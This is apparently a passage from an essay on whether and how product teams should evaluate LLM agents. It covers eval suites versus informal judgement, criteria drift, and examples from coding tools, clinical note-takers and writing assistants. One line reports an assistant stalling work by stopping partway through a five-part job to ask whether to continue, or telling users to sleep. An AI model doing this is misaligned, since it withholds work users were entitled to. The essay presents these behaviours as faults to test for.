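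This is a good reason not to repeat the laboratory's work. A start-up gains little by checking whether a leading model can write Python or grammatical sentences. Chaves also agrees with Husain that ready-made scores for qualities such as "helpfulness" and "coherence" are useless, partly because the laboratories have already optimised their models so heavily for these qualities.

But no laboratory has tested the shop's refund tool. If the tool expects an amount in pence and the agent sends it in pounds, the agent can interpret the policy correctly and still refund 40p for a £40 kettle. Reganti and Badam make the same point about products in general in O'Reilly's article. It also applies to some coding tools. Chaves would want at least a couple of evals for an agent that converts code found only inside one corporation, because the job is so specific to that company.

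Tests can also influence what the laboratory does next. Goyal says that Braintrust's customers collect evals to share with the laboratories, so that future models handle their work better. A laboratory can do much more with 50 failed tasks and a definition of success for each than with a report that the model "feels weak on contracts".

### Whether tests repay their cost

Claude Code's makers told Latent Space in 2025 that they had rewritten the program from scratch every three or four weeks. Any test tied to its internal workings would have been obsolete within a month. Sceptics can also cite hamel.dev, which reports that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time in its writers' own projects. But most of that time goes into reading outputs and understanding failures, which a careful team without a test suite also has to do.

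Anthropic replies that 20 to 50 tasks are enough at first, and that when a better model comes out, teams without evals face weeks of testing while those with evals can upgrade in days. Anthropic gives no data for this comparison, and it sells models, so it gains when customers switch to new ones quickly. The claim is still plausible. Anthropic (2026) describes a set of tests for the video editor Descript, built from real users' projects, that measures quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours each time the model changes. The paper doesn't say how long this took before.

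Whether a suite pays for itself depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose the shop needs 60 hours to build one and 5 hours to run and update it for each new model, while trying out a model by hand takes 20 hours. The suite saves 15 hours per model and breaks even after four. With a new model every two months, that takes eight months. If the shop redesigns its agent every six months and has to rebuild the suite each time, it spends 60 hours to save 45. (This counts only staff time. One prevented fault could be worth more than all of it.)

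Goyal argues that good evals outlast both models and agent software if they record what users are trying to do. A test that checks whether the customer received exactly one refund will still work after a redesign, but one that requires the agent to call particular tools in a set order probably won't. Zapier ran into this problem when it tried new models on tests built from an old one.

Writing tests also takes less work now that coding agents can do it. Cherny used to feel awkward about asking colleagues to add unit tests, but now he always asks because Claude can write them. Deciding what to test is still slow. When an audience member asked whether Anthropic would build more eval tools, Wu said customers were limited less by tools than by the skill and time needed to build good evals.

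Rapid change can be a reason to have tests. The Claude Code team cut the tool's standing instructions by 80% for its newest models, while older models still receive the full set. Examples that had helped older models were limiting newer ones, and rules that were right 90% of the time caused confusion in the other 10%. Shihipar told Willison that the work took a bunch of evals. Without them, the team would have had to judge by feel which instructions each model still needed.

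Shankar and Husain, writing on hamel.dev, propose a starting point that takes much less work. They suggest that whenever the team makes a significant change, one person who understands the users should spend half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs. If a line or two of code can catch a fault, the team should probably add the check. It should build an LLM judge only for failures important enough to justify the labelling. A small company could follow this advice for months without building anything like a test suite, but it would need someone with the right expertise to keep reading the outputs.

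### Taste and criteria drift

Some qualities are hard to define in advance. Shihipar calls the design of an agent's tools "more of an art", and says that his question-asking tool was hard to evaluate because its quality depends partly on what users prefer. A participant in the study by van der Maden and colleagues had trouble applying a rule about appropriate content to a music catalogue, because lyrics contain many rude words and one artist performs under the name Child Abuse.

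Defenders of evals answer that a team can start from judged examples instead of a definition, and draw its criteria from the reasons that recur in those judgements. Goyal calls this encoding taste. The shop did something similar when it sorted the notes on its traces into kinds of failure.

The Claude Code team has done something similar. Users hate it when Claude tells them to go to sleep, or finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue. Hardly anyone would have thought to rule out either behaviour in a specification, but both are easy to test for once someone has complained. Descript's product team settled on three broad criteria for its editing agent: it should not break things, should do what the user asked, and should do it well. LLM judges apply the team's detailed criteria, and people periodically check the judges.

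People often change their standards while they grade, which hamel.dev calls criteria drift. In its example, a support agent passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. A reviewer may approve the first few conversations before realising how frustrating the process is for customers. The policy and the agent haven't changed, but the reviewer now has a better idea of what good service looks like.

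Drift leaves labels that contradict each other. Suppose a reviewer at the shop grades 100 conversations and decides after the fortieth that an agent must not make customers repeat their whole story to a human. If 30% of the conversations have this fault, the first 40 include about 12 that the reviewer passed and would now fail. An LLM judge that applied the final standard perfectly would agree with only about 88% of the labels. Staff should regrade the early conversations first, or they might spend days correcting a judge that was right.

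Both sides can use this finding. It counts against writing detailed criteria before seeing any outputs, and according to hamel.dev, reviewers with a checklist may overlook everything that isn't on it. It also counts against relying on unrecorded impressions, because a reviewer who has become stricter can easily conclude that the agent has got worse.

Written criteria never capture all of a person's taste, and a story can meet every one of them and still be boring. Goyal admits that a product will often pass its evals and "still suck", in which case the product manager has to improve the evals. That only works if someone keeps using the product and trusts their own judgement when it disappoints them.

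Relying on taste alone can also be absurd. In *Evals Are Broken, Use Them Anyway* (Khan, 2026), a speaker from the coding-agent company Cline criticises both people who trust benchmark scores too much and people who trust only vibes. According to AI Engineer's transcript, the speaker says that someone in the second group, when asked why they like Claude Opus, may answer "I like talking to her." That preference may be sincere, but it gives Cline very little useful information.

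### Results that don't say what to fix

Most of the product builders interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues had trouble turning results into improvements. Partly for this reason, the researchers describe vibe checks and similar practices as "necessary adaptations" to language models rather than poor methods. They give four reasons. Companies use general-purpose models for specific jobs. Outputs vary, and users can legitimately disagree about which is best. Familiar metrics often don't match users' experience. Finally, new evaluation tools can take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth.

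These are good reasons to doubt that formal tests are enough. They are weaker evidence that informal judgement is necessary, because the interviews recorded how people work, not whether their products turned out better. A practice can also be common because it takes few resources. Van der Maden and colleagues want teams to make their informal checks more systematic, so they offer little support to a company that wants to rely on impressions alone.

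A result can also guide a decision before anyone knows what caused it. If a reliable comparison shows that the new version of the shop's agent refunds the wrong item twice as often as the old one, the shop can keep the old version while it looks for the cause.

Some tests do narrow the search. One participant's team listed the things that must never happen, worked out which hazards could lead to them, and turned the resulting constraints into requirements. Each test was tied to a requirement, so a failure at least showed which one the product had broken. Another participant chose only measures "that I can actively do something to improve". This keeps the work practical, but a company that followed this rule strictly would stop measuring serious problems it didn't yet know how to solve.

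A demonstration that Goyal gave Aakash shows what reading answers and scoring them each contribute. Goyal built a simple assistant to answer questions about work recorded in Linear, a task-tracking program. When asked which tasks were assigned to the user, it said it was happy to help and asked what the user wanted. Goyal read a few such answers and judged them bad. He then created a scoring function, which gave every answer a zero. The assistant had no access to Linear, so his next step was to connect it.

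Anyone who read one answer could have guessed the cause, so the zeros added nothing at that point. Goyal created the score so that colleagues could reuse it later, after they had added questions and changed the instructions. By then, perhaps no single person will remember how the old answers read.

### A coding tool, a clinical note-taker and a writing assistant

A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study said that evaluation "has to be proportional to what is at stake". The methods that will work also depend on the amount of traffic, how easy it is to check an answer and the team's expertise.

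| | Coding tool used by its makers | Clinical note-taker | Small writing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely harm from a mistake | A bug, occasionally lost data or a security hole | A wrong diagnosis or dose | A dull paragraph |
| Traffic | Very high | High across many clinics | Perhaps 100 conversations a day |
| Checking an answer | Code can do much of it | A clinician can, given time | Mostly taste |
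| Team's expertise | Same as the users' | Engineers need clinicians | The builder writes |
| Sensible start | Staff use and a few dozen tasks | Clinicians' tests before launch | Saved prompts and blind marks |

The case for informality is strongest for the coding tool. Chaves adds that programmers check the agent's work and complain loudly, and that they can correct its errors without anyone getting hurt. This was a little optimistic even at the time, since generated code can contain security flaws that its user doesn't notice.

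This has become less true as people read less of the code. In 2025 Cherny said that a human at Anthropic still reviewed changes. By July 2026 Claude Tag, an agent that works in the company's chat channels, was producing 65% of the product engineering team's accepted code changes, and automated review alone could approve changes to the outer parts of a product. People still reviewed the most critical ones. The team took more than six months to reach this point. It kept human reviewers on a set of files until the automated reviewer was catching every issue in them. As it reduced human review, it also added changes that had caused incidents to an eval set.

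Informal judgement is poorly suited to a clinical note-taker. A participant who worked on such a product said that "one word wrong can negate the rest of the entire clinical report". Suppose an error reverses the meaning of one note in 1,000. If clinics use the product to write 1,000 notes a day, that is about one such error a day. An engineer who reads 100 notes has about a 10% chance of seeing one, and might not recognise it. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below one in 1,000, clinicians would have to check about 3,000 notes and find no such error.

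Few companies could do that for every release. A cheaper test would use staged consultations full of details that are easy to get wrong, such as "no chest pain", the left knee, or a dose of 15 milligrams rather than 50. Clinicians would decide which details matter, and code could check many of them. This test can expose a weakness quickly but can't show how often it occurs in real clinics, so the company would also need to sample live notes and record doctors' corrections. Informal judgement is still useful, because a doctor might notice that an accurate note doesn't give the reason for the visit until the second page.

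High stakes are a reason to test carefully, but a company may still not do so. The participant's team started with gut feeling and also used star ratings and an LLM judge that scored truthfulness and completeness. The participant believed that evaluation tools should exist before the features they test, but described the team's evaluation as "definitely not in a place where it's been formalized".

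An A/B test is hardly worth running for the writing assistant. At 100 conversations a day, the test would need nearly four weeks to detect even a five-point change in a 70% success rate. The builder can learn more in an afternoon by running 30 saved prompts through both versions and grading the outputs without knowing which version produced them. Another writer could grade them too, in case the builder's taste is unusual. The product should still have a few tests in code, most importantly one that checks that it never overwrites a user's chapter without keeping a copy.

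If the company began selling the assistant to schools, the builder would no longer resemble the typical user. A story that frightened an eight-year-old would matter much more than a dull one. Even if the model and software stayed the same, the company would need teachers to judge examples and help write down what is acceptable.
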